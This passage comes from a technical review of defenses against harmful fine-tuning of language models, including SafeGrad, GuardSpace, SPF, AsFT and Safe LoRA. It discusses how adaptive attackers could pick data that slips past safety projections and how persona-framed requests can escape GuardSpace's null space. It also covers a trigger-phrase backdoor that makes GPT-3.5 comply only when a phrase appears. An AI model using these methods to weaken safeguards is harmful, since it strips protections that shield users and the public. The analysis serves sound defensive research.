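The projection removes only a small part of a harmful update, but to first order that part accounts for all of the rise in alignment loss. A small step against g changes the alignment loss by about −η g·a, which for wholly harmful data is a rise of 0.16 η‖g‖‖a‖. The cosine of −0.16 is also much larger in magnitude than chance would typically produce. Two random directions among 65,000 weights, the number in a single rank-8 adapter, would typically have a cosine of about 0.004 in magnitude.

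The remainder matters only if it does harm that the safety sample doesn't register. To make this precise, let s be the gradient of a safety loss taken over every harmful prompt the model might ever meet. Nobody can compute s, but it shows what the defense needs. Ignoring the 1.3% change in length, the projected gradient has this cosine with s:

cos(g, s) − cos(g, a) × cos(a, s)

If a and s point the same way, the result is zero and no first-order harm survives. If g conflicts equally with both, at −0.16, a cosine of 0.9 between a and s gives −0.16 + 0.144 = −0.016, so a tenth of the harm survives. A cosine of 0.5 gives −0.08, so half survives. The outcome depends on how well the sample represents the prompts outside it, and hardly at all on the length of the remainder.

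An adaptive attacker would therefore benefit from data that conflict with s but barely with a. If g·a is zero or positive, SafeGrad doesn't project, so the update keeps all of its harm outside the sample.

The alignment gradient that SafeGrad adds at each step can make up for some of this. In the example where half the harm survives, this gradient cancels that half if ρa is at least 16% as long as g. But the alignment loss measures drift on the sample, so if the answers to the sample barely change while other refusals weaken, the alignment gradient stays small and the correction is weak.

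In the tests by Yi and colleagues, *a* seems to have represented *s* well, since HS could not have stayed as low as it did if the sample had missed much of the harm. But the setup made a good match likely, because the harmful training examples and the safety sample came from one expanded version of BeaverTails, and the test prompts came from BeaverTails too. The reported HS figures also stop at 25% harmful data, where the cosine is only −0.05, so they don't show what happens when it reaches −0.16.

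Yi and colleagues also tracked the cosine through a run with 25% harmful data. It was negative throughout before the projection and exactly zero afterwards, but the formula requires that zero, so it confirms only that the code implements the formula correctly.

### Eight random subspaces

Lu and colleagues argue that harmful directions are so common that no defense can block enough of them. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a deliberately restricted form of LoRA. The update to each weight matrix is ΔW = BAᵀ, where A and B are single columns. They draw A at random and freeze it, start B at zero, and train only B on harmful data. Freezing A prevents the optimizer from turning the update toward an easier subspace, as it could in ordinary LoRA.

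HS ended above 65 in all eight runs, each with a different random choice of A. In the paper's main test, where a tenth of the data was harmful, the model reached 67.8 with ordinary rank-16 LoRA and no defense. The handicap therefore seems to have weakened the attack only slightly. Eight successes in eight runs show that success isn't rare, though they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

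The cosine similarity between any two of the eight updates was below 0.01 in absolute value. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that a model's refusals can be bypassed in many independent ways, so a defense that blocks some of them leaves others open.

The runs don't test that conclusion directly, because no defense was active. They show that updates in a random subspace can break refusals, but not that updates in the subspace GuardSpace or SafeGrad leaves open can do the same. Elsewhere the paper tests Lisa, Vaccine, Booster and DeepAlign, but none of these is a projection defense.

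The near-zero cosines are also weaker evidence than they appear. For one matrix, the cosine between two such updates is

cos(B₁, B₂) × cos(A₁, A₂)

Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, and averaging over many matrices brings the overall figure lower. The updates would therefore be nearly orthogonal even if all eight runs had learned the same B. The result follows from how the experiment draws A, so it can't show whether the runs weakened refusals in different ways.

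Blocking one direction could stop several orthogonal attacks. Suppose that every harmful prompt produces the activation (1, 0), and that an attack succeeds if it raises one output by 1 on that activation. One run draws A₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and another draws A₂ = (0.8, −0.6), which are orthogonal. Training scales the first into the update (1, 1.33) and the second into (1, −0.75). Both attacks succeed, and the updates are still orthogonal, since 1×1 − 1.33×0.75 = 0. But only the first entry of each update affects the output on (1, 0), so a projector that deletes this entry leaves (0, 1.33) and (0, −0.75), which have no effect on that activation.

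The eight successes are consistent with two explanations. Harmful directions may be everywhere, as Lu and colleagues believe, or harmful prompts may share a few directions that almost any random subspace overlaps slightly. A well-chosen projection would work only in the second case. Repeating the eight runs with GuardSpace's projector switched on would help distinguish the two.

Harmless training can also succeed in random subspaces. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) defines a task's intrinsic dimension as the size of the smallest subspace in which training reaches a satisfactory solution. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) cites an intrinsic dimension of 1,861 for BERT-base, an early language model with 110 million parameters, on a paraphrase-detection task. Within a random subspace of that size, the model reached 90% of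 full fine-tuning's performance.

By comparison, the subspaces in the harmful runs were large. A single B for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 4,096 trainable numbers, or one for every 4,096 in the matrix. But if the runs adapted every linear layer, as the paper's standard setup does, the total is about 1.4 million. It isn't surprising that a pretrained model can learn a new behavior, harmful or not, by training that many numbers.

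### From a usable direction to a successful attack

Lu and colleagues support the experiment with two propositions. One is that updates built from independent random vectors A are nearly orthogonal when the vectors are long, whatever values B takes. This is correct, and it is also why the measured cosines are uninformative.

The other concerns whether training can make progress. Let G be the gradient of the harmful loss for one weight matrix. The gradient for B is GA. If G isn't zero, the vectors A for which GA = 0 form a lower-dimensional subspace, and a randomly drawn A lands in it with probability zero. So some B almost surely lowers the harmful loss. The paper extends this to defenses that block k of d input directions, where k is much smaller than d, by replacing G with its projected form.

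The extension requires the projected gradient to be non-zero, which is the point in dispute. If the attacker trains on prompts from GuardSpace's sample and the null space is exact, the projected gradient δ(Px)ᵀ is zero, and no choice of A helps. For prompts outside the sample, the projected gradient is usually non-zero, so the proposition applies. But the proposition would also apply to a defense that blocked 4,095 of 4,096 directions, as long as the gradient had some component along the remaining one. Because it holds for nearly any value of k, it can't show that a particular defense blocks too little.

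A non-zero gradient may also be very small. A random direction A captures on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of G, or about 0.02%. And the loss may fall steadily but level off before the model begins to comply. Lu and colleagues concede that their proposition doesn't guarantee convergence, and rely on the eight runs to show that the attack succeeds in practice.

We still need to know whether the available subspace contains any good solution. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian et al., 2026) studies this question for neural networks in general. Training in a random subspace tends to fail below a threshold number of dimensions and succeed above it, and the change is sharp. The threshold depends on the shape of the region where the loss is low.

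Suppose the low-loss region in a three-dimensional space is a plane that doesn't pass through the starting point. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly hit the plane, so one trainable number is enough. If the low-loss region is a line instead, a random line will almost certainly miss it, and training needs a random plane, with two trainable numbers. When the random line misses, the gradient along it is still non-zero at the start, so training moves as close to the low-loss region as it can and stops with a loss that is too high.

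The eight runs put undefended Llama above this threshold for harmful training. A projection might push it back below, depending on which directions it removes. Cheng and colleagues show that, for a simple bowl-shaped loss, two problems with the same curvature and the same distance to a solution can need different numbers of dimensions, depending on whether the solution lies along steep or flat directions of the bowl. Their theory concerns random subspaces, whereas a provider chooses which directions to block, so removing a few important ones could hinder harmful training more than removing many at random. An attacker can also change which directions matter, because the choice of training data changes the loss.

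### Blocking more directions leaves less room to learn

If harmful activations pointed in random directions, the survival share would depend only on how many directions the provider blocks. By symmetry, each of the d entries of a random unit vector contributes 1/d to its squared length on average. Blocking k of them therefore leaves

1 − k/d

The figures below are for d = 4,096. The middle row matches GuardSpace's default of 520 prompts, if the implementation stores one independent activation per prompt.

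| Blocked directions | Squared length that survives | Length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 520 | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| 4,000 | 2.3% | 15.3% |

Blocking 40 directions would do almost nothing against random activations, while blocking 4,000 would cut the effect of each training step to about 1/43. But if the activations of math problems also pointed in random directions, an honest customer training a math tutor would be slowed just as much as the attacker. A longer run or a higher learning rate would help both catch up.

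A useful projection therefore has to affect harmful prompts more than ordinary ones, and GuardSpace appears to do this in its own tests. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on math data, a tenth of which was harmful. With the defense, average accuracy was 54.5% and average HS was 3.2%, compared with 53.3% and 45.3% for undefended LoRA. Such a large difference in HS with no loss of accuracy would be hard to explain if harmful and mathematical activations had been equally likely to fall in the blocked directions.

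Lu and colleagues found some direct evidence that harmful prompts cluster. They compared the final hidden states of 100 unfamiliar malicious questions with that of one question about making a bomb. The average squared distance was about 2.5, compared with about 6.8 for 100 harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts were movie reviews, which differ from the bomb question in format as well as intent. Harmless questions with similar wording and length would have been a stricter comparison.

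The intrinsic-dimension results suggest that a provider could block many input directions and still leave enough free dimensions for ordinary tasks. Even with 4,000 input directions blocked, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 96 × 4,096 = 393,216 free dimensions, far more than the 1,861 that BERT needed for paraphrase detection. Harmful training can use those dimensions too. The eight random runs show that about 1.4 million trainable numbers are enough to break Llama's refusals, but they don't establish the minimum, so a provider can't tell from them whether blocking more directions would stop the attack before it stopped the customer's task.

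An adaptive attacker can also worsen this tradeoff by choosing harmful training prompts whose activations resemble those of legitimate ones. The closer the resemblance, the more of the legitimate task a provider has to give up to block them. On BeaverTails, Huang and colleagues blocked up to 31% of harmless examples to catch every harmful example they had, even though nobody had chosen the harmful examples to resemble harmless ones.

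## Is there a separate safety subspace to protect?

A provider could block harmful updates with little effect on customers' legitimate fine-tuning if refusals depended on directions that ordinary tasks rarely use. Researchers call such a set of directions a safety subspace. Several defenses depend on one existing, but a study of five models found none that was specific to safety. The evidence on the two sides is not fully comparable, because some researchers measure gradients, others differences between finished models, and others activations.

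### Refusal gradients use few directions

Zhang and colleagues, who developed SPF, make the most detailed case for a compact subspace. They applied SPF's decomposition to the gradient of a loss on written refusals and to gradients from math and code data. The table shows how much of each gradient's squared length lies in the ten largest components.

| Model | Safety | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
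| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 32% | 40% |

They also tracked the cosine between the safety gradient and each task's gradient while training the Llama model. It was strongly negative for harmful data. For math and code it fluctuated around zero but was negative more often than positive, which would explain why harmless fine-tuning slowly erodes refusals. The slightly positive cosine that Yi and colleagues found on clean data doesn't seriously conflict with this, since they used a different safety loss and model, and both results are close to zero.

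The third finding is that one safety example gives nearly the same main directions as a whole batch. If the columns of U and V hold the main directions of two gradients, their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / min(k_U, k_V)

where k_U and k_V are the numbers of columns. The overlap is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Zhang and colleagues found values above 0.8. How impressive this is depends on the number of columns, which their definition leaves open. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two random sets of ten directions would overlap by about 0.002, but two random sets of 2,000 would overlap by about 0.49.

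The compactness may also have more to do with refusals than with safety. Each token adds one product δxᵀ to a layer's gradient, so a gradient can't have more components than there are tokens, and refusals repeat the same few phrases. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the code data are database queries, which are also short. But queries vary much more than refusals do. Measuring the gradient of another stock reply, such as a polite greeting, would help separate the two explanations.

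One of SPF's ablations suggests that a single example doesn't always protect against every category of harm. A general request to bypass security checks did so about as well as a batch of 64 examples. But an example from one category, such as a request to crack a WiFi password, protected against that category and sometimes failed to protect against others.

SPF's proof that customers can still learn their tasks doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that the deleted directions are random relative to the customer's gradient. Deleting 10 of 4,096 directions would then slow training by a factor of only 4,096/4,086, or about 1.002. But SPF exists because the safety gradient and the customer's gradient tend to conflict, so their relationship isn't random. If a task depended heavily on those 10 directions, deleting them would slow training much more.

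### The direction in which alignment moved the weights

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, as Safe LoRA does, and call it the alignment direction. They then move the aligned model's weights along this direction, and separately along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning update, and record how far each move can go before safety breaks down.

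| Model | Tolerated move along the alignment direction | Tolerated move along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues describe the safe region as a narrow basin, long in the alignment direction and steep at the sides. AsFT therefore adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

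λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

C projects onto the directions that alignment changed, so the penalty grows with the part of the update that falls outside them.

The measurements show that some moves orthogonal to the alignment direction are very damaging, but not that such moves are in general. A random direction is almost entirely orthogonal to the alignment direction, yet the earlier study that gave AsFT the idea of a basin found that models tolerate random moves well. The harmful direction in the table came from training on harmful data, so it was bound to damage safety.

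Yang and colleagues also report that harmful updates have a cosine of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random updates, and conclude that alignment encodes safety. But a random direction across seven billion weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so their random baseline needs an explanation. They also trained on benign data but don't include those cosines in their table, so benign updates may be just as orthogonal to the alignment direction.

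The defense also doesn't match the measurement. The measurement follows a single line through weight space, while C allows any update whose columns lie in the column space of the weight difference. For example, suppose alignment changed a 2 by 2 matrix by [1 0; 0 0], with the semicolon separating the rows. C leaves the update [0 5; 0 0] unchanged, although its cosine with the alignment change is zero. C also has the same formula as Safe LoRA's exact projection, so it has the same problem with an invertible weight difference, which makes AsFT's penalty vanish.

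AsFT nonetheless works well in its own tests. On news classification, its HS averaged 4.1% over five poison ratios, compared with 21.5% for undefended training, and accuracy was about the same. In an ablation, penalizing the part of the update outside the alignment directions lowered HS, while penalizing the part inside them did not. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the basin, but the outside part may be much larger, in which case penalizing it could help just by shrinking the update.

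*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests that explanation on a projection modeled on Safe LoRA. In a Llama model, the projection shrank a harmful update to 8% of its original length, and the model then refused 94–98% of harmful prompts. Shrinking the original update to the same length without changing its direction gave the same result. With a second attacker, the refusal rate was 92–94% for both methods and 94–96% for a random subspace of the same dimension. In this test, the alignment subspace gave no benefit beyond making the update smaller. AsFT may do better because it acts during training, but showing that would require the same control.

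### Why AsFT and SafeGrad don't contradict each other

AsFT treats the alignment direction as safe and discourages movement away from it. SafeGrad removes movement along the alignment gradient and allows everything at right angles to it. The two methods refer to different directions, so these policies aren't opposites. The alignment direction is the difference between two finished models, while the alignment gradient is the direction in which the safety loss rises fastest from the current weights.

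Suppose that a model has two weights, u and v, and its safety loss is

½(u² + 100v²)

Alignment moved the model from (10, 0) to (0, 0), so the alignment direction runs along u. From (0, 0), the loss reaches 0.5 after a move of 1 along u but only 0.1 along v, which is the narrow basin AsFT describes.

Suppose fine-tuning has pushed the model to (0.1, 0.1). The gradient of the safety loss there is (0.1, 10), which points almost entirely along v. SafeGrad would remove updates that increase v and barely restrict movement along u. AsFT would penalize movement along v and leave movement along u unrestricted. Both defenses block the same damage, even though SafeGrad calls its direction safe and AsFT calls its direction dangerous.

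In a real model, the two directions could be related differently. Measuring the angle between them at several points during fine-tuning would show whether the example is realistic.

### When harm and usefulness fall together

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the alignment directions have any special connection to safety. They used three Qwen 2.5 and two Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the base and aligned versions and ordered its directions by size. They then fine-tuned the aligned model, projected the finished update onto some of those directions and measured what remained. For comparison, they used random subspaces of the same size.

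In the test closest to an attack, 20% of the training data came from the harmful part of BeaverTails and the rest from MetaMathQA, a set of math problems. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to harmful prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows each model's ratings before fine-tuning, after applying only the part of the update that lies in the top half of the alignment directions, and after applying the whole update.

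| Model | Math accuracy: before / half / whole | Harmfulness: before / half / whole |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% / 52% / 60% | 1.55 / 1.79 / 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% / 65% / 73% | 1.47 / 1.69 / 1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% / 75% / 81% | 1.30 / 1.60 / 1.96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 25% / 37% | 2.80 / 3.05 / 3.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 25% / 30% | 1.74 / 2.15 / 3.08 |

Averaged over the five models, keeping half the directions preserved 37% of the gain in math and 38% of the rise in harmfulness. The projection made the models safer only by undoing a similar share of the useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues report the same pattern from deleting the top alignment directions instead of keeping them. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they deleted random directions, while math accuracy fell faster.

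They also fine-tuned on purely harmful and purely useful data. The alignment directions held no more of either update's squared length than random directions did, but the part they held had a larger effect. In Llama 2 7B, a harmful update confined to half of the alignment directions gave a harmfulness score of 2.61, compared with about 2.1 for random subspaces. This counts against the assumption in AsFT and Safe LoRA that updates are safer within the space of alignment directions.

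Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify everything and have no particular link to safety, but their results suggest there may still be a weaker link. On average, a subspace spanned by half of the alignment directions preserved 47% of the math gain from the purely useful data, compared with 35% for a random subspace of the same size. It preserved 54% of the rise in harmfulness from the purely harmful data, compared with 30% for the random subspace. The alignment directions therefore seem to matter somewhat more for harm than for math, though the math accuracy gains are small and rounded to the nearest point.

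Some table entries are hard to explain. After the mixed training, removing a random 1% of directions from the Qwen 7B update halved the rise in harmfulness, from 0.66 to 0.33, and took away three of the seven points gained in math. Deleting so little shouldn't have such a large effect, though rounding might be responsible because the models use 16-bit weights. The paper's two tables for the mixed data also disagree in places; the 52% figure for the smallest Qwen model, for example, is 55% in the other table. The broad pattern holds in all five models, but small differences between subspaces deserve little weight.

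### What the alignment difference contains

The difference between a base model and its aligned version is unlikely to isolate safety, because developers also teach the model other skills during alignment. In the same tables, Llama 2 7B solved 5% of the math problems before alignment and 20% after. The smallest Qwen model improved from 21% to 47%. A subspace built from that difference should therefore help with math too.

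Ponkshe and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the tests with models trained only on safe answers. But this training only reduced the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. Math accuracy was about 2%, so there was also little useful behavior to protect. The safety direction from these models is purer but weak. Another run on the 1B Llama model, using a different training method, gave similar results.

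On two Qwen models, the projections barely changed scores on a test of general knowledge, so a loss of coherence doesn't explain the drop in harmfulness. The models also refused only 3–6% of harmless prompts, so they hadn't started refusing everything.

### Overlapping subspaces can still leave something to protect

A safety subspace might exist outside the alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared updates directly, using Zhang and colleagues' overlap measure. Harmful fine-tuning and alignment change refusals in opposite ways, so if safety had its own directions, those two updates should share them. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the overlap between harmful and alignment updates was never the largest. With the developers' aligned models, harmful and math updates overlapped most.

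However, the harmful and math updates started from the same weights and went through the same short training, while alignment was a separate and much longer process. This alone could make the first two more alike. The measure also compares each update's largest directions, which may not control refusals. Suppose math training changes directions 1, 2 and 3, harmful training changes 1, 2 and 4, and only direction 4 affects refusals. The overlap is two thirds, yet a provider could block direction 4 without affecting the math update.

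A different problem is that the models' activations on two collections of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with their activations on math prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by running 5,000 prompts from each of the three sets through the models and comparing the hidden states of the last generated token.

The models may still be able to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 1) and (5, −1), and harmless ones produce (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), a single line separates the groups although each spans the whole plane. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that other researchers have found directions in activations that switch refusals on and off in a given model. They object to the stronger claim that safety has a stable subspace of its own, which providers can fix in place without affecting other learning.

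GuardSpace, though, depends on the span of the harmful activations. In this example, their null space contains only zero, so the adapters couldn't learn anything. GuardSpace doesn't need harmful and ordinary activations to occupy separate subspaces, but the stored activations must leave some directions unblocked. A math activation that lies partly in blocked directions slows training without stopping it, just as a harmful one does. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, math accuracy matched that of undefended training, which suggests that enough directions remained for that task.

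### Deleting an update or training around it

Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates only after training. SafeGrad, SPF and GuardSpace act during training, so the optimizer can adapt.

Suppose a task requires two weights to add up to 1, and safety requires the second to stay at zero. Starting from (0, 0), ordinary training reaches (0.5, 0.5). Deleting the second weight's change afterwards gives (0.5, 0), so half of the task is lost. If the provider instead blocks the second weight from the start, training raises the first until it reaches (1, 0). This completes the task and preserves safety, even though the unconstrained update combined progress on the task with damage to safety.

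SPF's results are consistent with this. Its Llama model's score on database queries rose from 26.4% to 98.0%, compared with 98.3% without the defense. But Zhang and colleagues blocked only ten directions per matrix, while Ponkshe and colleagues often discarded hundreds or thousands, so timing may not be the main reason SPF preserved more task performance. Applying the same projection during training in one run and after training in another would show how much timing matters.

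Training can't always get around a constraint. If the task had required the second weight itself to equal 1, no other route would exist. But an optimizer that can find another route to a customer's task may also find one to harmful behavior.

### What entanglement gives an attacker

Directions shared by safety and useful behavior help the attacker, because a provider can't block them entirely without also restricting legitimate customers. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a method that avoids this restriction by protecting only the directions specific to safety. It estimates one subspace for safety and another for useful behavior, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second. If safety uses directions 1 and 2 and useful tasks use 2 and 3, the provider protects only direction 1. This doesn't restrict customers, but it leaves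 direction 2 open to the attacker. The method therefore protects less of the safety subspace as the overlap grows.

SafeGrad and SPF can avoid some of this loss because they remove a component of the customer's gradient only when it conflicts with safety. A math update that moves the model along a shared direction is therefore left intact if the movement is toward safety, while a harmful update in the opposite direction loses that component. The overlap measure used by Ponkshe and colleagues doesn't account for the sign of the movement, so a high overlap doesn't rule out a defense that depends on it. But if a legitimate task needs the same movement that weakens refusals, checking the sign doesn't help, and the provider has to choose between the task and the refusals.

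## Can identity-shifting or benign-looking data weaken safety anyway?

Most tests of projection defenses use training data with openly harmful answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that an attacker may not need such data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, and the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat directly, on three types of data. Explicitly harmful data paired harmful requests with harmful answers. Identity-shifting data contained nothing harmful but taught the model a persona that puts obedience first. Ordinary benign data came from public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly.

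They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before / after | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% / 88.8% | 0.3% / 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% / 91.8% | 0.3% / 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 5 passes | 0% / 49.1% | 0% / 72.1% |
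| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 passes | 0% / 87.3% | 0% / 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% / 31.8% | 0.3% / 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% / 23.9% | 0.6% / 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the text ahead of a conversation that sets the model's role.

Ten identity-shifting examples could do about as much damage as ten harmful ones, and none of the moderation tools tested by Qi and colleagues flagged them. The Llama runs used a batch size of ten, so each pass over the data was a single training step, and the harmfulness rate had already reached 54.2% after three steps.

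In the identity-shifting test, the harmful requests also addressed the model as the persona. This framing alone didn't cause the harm, since both models scored 0% with it before training. But the test doesn't show how the fine-tuned models would answer the same requests without the persona. That matters a good deal to a provider whose safety sample contains only plain requests, though hardly to attackers, who write their own prompts.

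Benign data weakened safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every benign dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered the categories unevenly. If a provider's safety sample has the same gaps, a projection computed from it may give the least protection to the categories where refusals are already weakest.

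### Newer models

Harmless data still weaken the safety of newer models, but how much depends on the task and the training method. Zhang and colleagues trained three models for five passes on math problems and, separately, on database queries. The table shows the share of harmful test prompts that got harmful answers.

| Model | Before | After math | After database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 28.5% |
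| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 27.0% |

*Safe LoRA*, by contrast, reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca barely weakened the safety of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At a suitable learning rate, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose by only about 3%. A higher learning rate did more damage but also made the model much less useful. Guo and colleagues had found that 100 Alpaca examples severely damaged the safety of the similar Llama 3.1, but they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. Qi and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Alpaca more damaging.

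Ordinary benign data are therefore less reliable than a persona for an attacker who wants to weaken a model's safety. But honest customers usually fine-tune on such data, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues suspect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most well-intentioned developers don't know their fine-tuned model has become less safe.

### Defenses that wait for a trigger

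Several defenses act only when an update looks harmful. SafeGrad, for example, projects the customer's gradient only if it conflicts with the alignment gradient, meaning that their cosine is negative. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of +0.02 on clean data, so SafeGrad's projection would do nothing on an average clean batch. Some individual batches may still conflict, and Zhang and colleagues found slightly more conflict than agreement on math and code.

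*Safe LoRA* projects a layer's update only if the projection would change it enough, which seems less likely with harmless data. The paper reports a score for how close the updates were to their projections, summed over layers. On Llama 2, the score was 0.80 for Alpaca and 0.45 for purely harmful data. The score depends on an update's size as well as its direction, but the Alpaca run had about 500 times as many training steps, so a smaller update probably doesn't explain its higher score.

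A result in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* may show the condition failing. On clean math data, Safe LoRA had an HS of 8.8% and an accuracy of 24.6%, exactly the same as LoRA with no defense. At every poison ratio above zero, the two methods' scores differed. The simplest explanation is that no layer met the condition on clean data, so the defense never acted. (A copying error in the table would look the same.)

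*Gradient Immunity*, by Huang and colleagues, has a similar limit. It blocks the gradients of examples that resemble stored harmful ones, but it has to let through data that look like an ordinary task. In six tests on openly harmful datasets, training left the attack success rate unchanged, at between 1% and 7%. One would expect this result when the threshold is strict enough to block every harmful example, because the model then learns nothing from them.

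### What SafeGrad has left without a conflict

SafeGrad adds the alignment gradient at every step, even when the projection does nothing. This resembles mixing refusals into the customer's data, which Qi and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Customer's data | No refusals added | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 refusals) |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 refusals) |
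| Alpaca | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 refusals) |

The refusals helped most against the persona and least against Alpaca, where 1,000 worked no better than 250 (21.8%). They never restored the original level of safety. SafeGrad might do better, because in Yi and colleagues' ablation its KL loss protected the model far more than training on written refusals did.

However, that loss is measured only on the safety sample. If a model learns to comply only when addressed as the persona, its answers to plain requests may barely change, and the added gradient would have little effect.

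Fine-tuning can produce this kind of split. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a particular phrase. The share of answers with the worst rating was 4.2% for plain requests and 63.3% for requests with the phrase. They deliberately included refusals of plain requests in the training data, so identity-shifting data may not separate the two cases as cleanly. But a safety sample of plain requests would have shown little of the damage to that model.

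Very short runs are also a problem, because SafeGrad doesn't filter the first update. One unfiltered step is negligible in a run of 1,000, but Llama 2 lost more than half its refusals in three steps of full fine-tuning. Those steps used five times the learning rate that Yi and colleagues use with LoRA, so a single unfiltered step in their setup should do much less damage.

### A persona can take a request outside the null space

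GuardSpace applies its projector P to every update, without needing a trigger. A training step on an activation x affects a later activation z in proportion to Px·Pz, which is zero if the safety sample covers z completely. GuardSpace should therefore preserve safety better than SafeGrad during fine-tuning on ordinary benign data, as long as later requests resemble the stored ones.

A persona can break that condition. A language model's activations at each token depend on the text before it, so a persona description changes the activations of every token that follows. The same harmful request then produces activations that differ from those the provider stored.

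Suppose a layer has three inputs. The first responds to harmful topics, the second to harmless topics and the third to the persona. The safety sample contains a plain harmful request, (1, 0, 0), so P deletes the first input. The attacker trains the model on harmless requests to the persona, (0, 0.8, 0.6), and later sends the persona a harmful request, (0.8, 0, 0.6). P leaves the training activation unchanged. The guarantee holds exactly for the plain harmful request, because its dot product with the training activation is zero. For the harmful request to the persona, the dot product is 0.36 with or without the projection, so training affects that request as much as it would have with no defense.

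Real activations don't separate this cleanly. If a persona's activations overlap with those of plain harmful requests, P removes some of the effect. A provider could measure this overlap by running its harmful prompts with and without a persona and comparing how much of each activation remains after applying P.

The provider could also compute P from harmful prompts placed under the customer's own system prompt. In the example, this would add (0.8, 0, 0.6) to the sample, so P would delete the third input as well as the first. Training on the persona could then no longer affect responses to harmful requests made to the persona. The provider would need a new projector for every job, and the extra prompts would leave fewer directions for the customer's task. SPARD already chooses safety examples to suit the customer's file, but from a fixed pool that may contain nothing like the persona.

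A safety subspace can also become outdated as the model changes. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies harmless fine-tuning of guard models, which classify text as safe or harmful. It multiplies the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless examples by five, so that this difference dominates the subspace. It computes the subspace from the starting model and keeps it fixed during training, so the subspace may no longer contain the difference if fine-tuning changes how the model represents harmful text. GuardSpace avoids this problem for its stored prompts when the null space is exact, but requests to a persona lack this protection.

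### Which harmless examples do the damage?

According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on benign examples weakens safety when those examples resemble harmful data in their gradients or internal representations. A provider that screens text would have trouble catching these examples, since they contain nothing objectionable. A projection may partly counter their effect, because it works on those same gradients and representations.

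On wholly harmful data, the customer's gradient had a cosine of −0.16 with the alignment gradient. Suppose a harmless example's gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with that harmful gradient. If the rest of the example's gradient is unrelated to the alignment gradient, its cosine with the alignment gradient is 0.9 × (−0.16), or about −0.14, and SafeGrad would treat it almost like harmful data. Without that assumption, the cosine could be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.29, so a gradient that closely resembles the harmful one may not conflict with the alignment gradient. An attacker who knew the defense would look for examples at the upper end of that range.

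Similarly, with GuardSpace, the more a training example's activations resemble those of the stored harmful prompts, the smaller Px is and the less the model learns from that example.

Resemblance to harmful data also explains only part of the damage. The 100 Alpaca examples that Guo and colleagues chose for looking least like it did about two thirds as much damage as random ones. These examples are a harder case for SafeGrad, because nothing suggests that their gradients conflict with the alignment gradient. They are not obviously harder for GuardSpace, which limits how much any update can change the model's responses to requests like the stored ones. Guo and colleagues used no defense here, so both points are inferences.

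*DataShield* (2026) tries to identify risky fine-tuning data across language models using a subspace the models share. If the same harmless-looking examples weaken safety in many models, an attacker could find them on an open model and submit them to a provider that keeps its weights secret.

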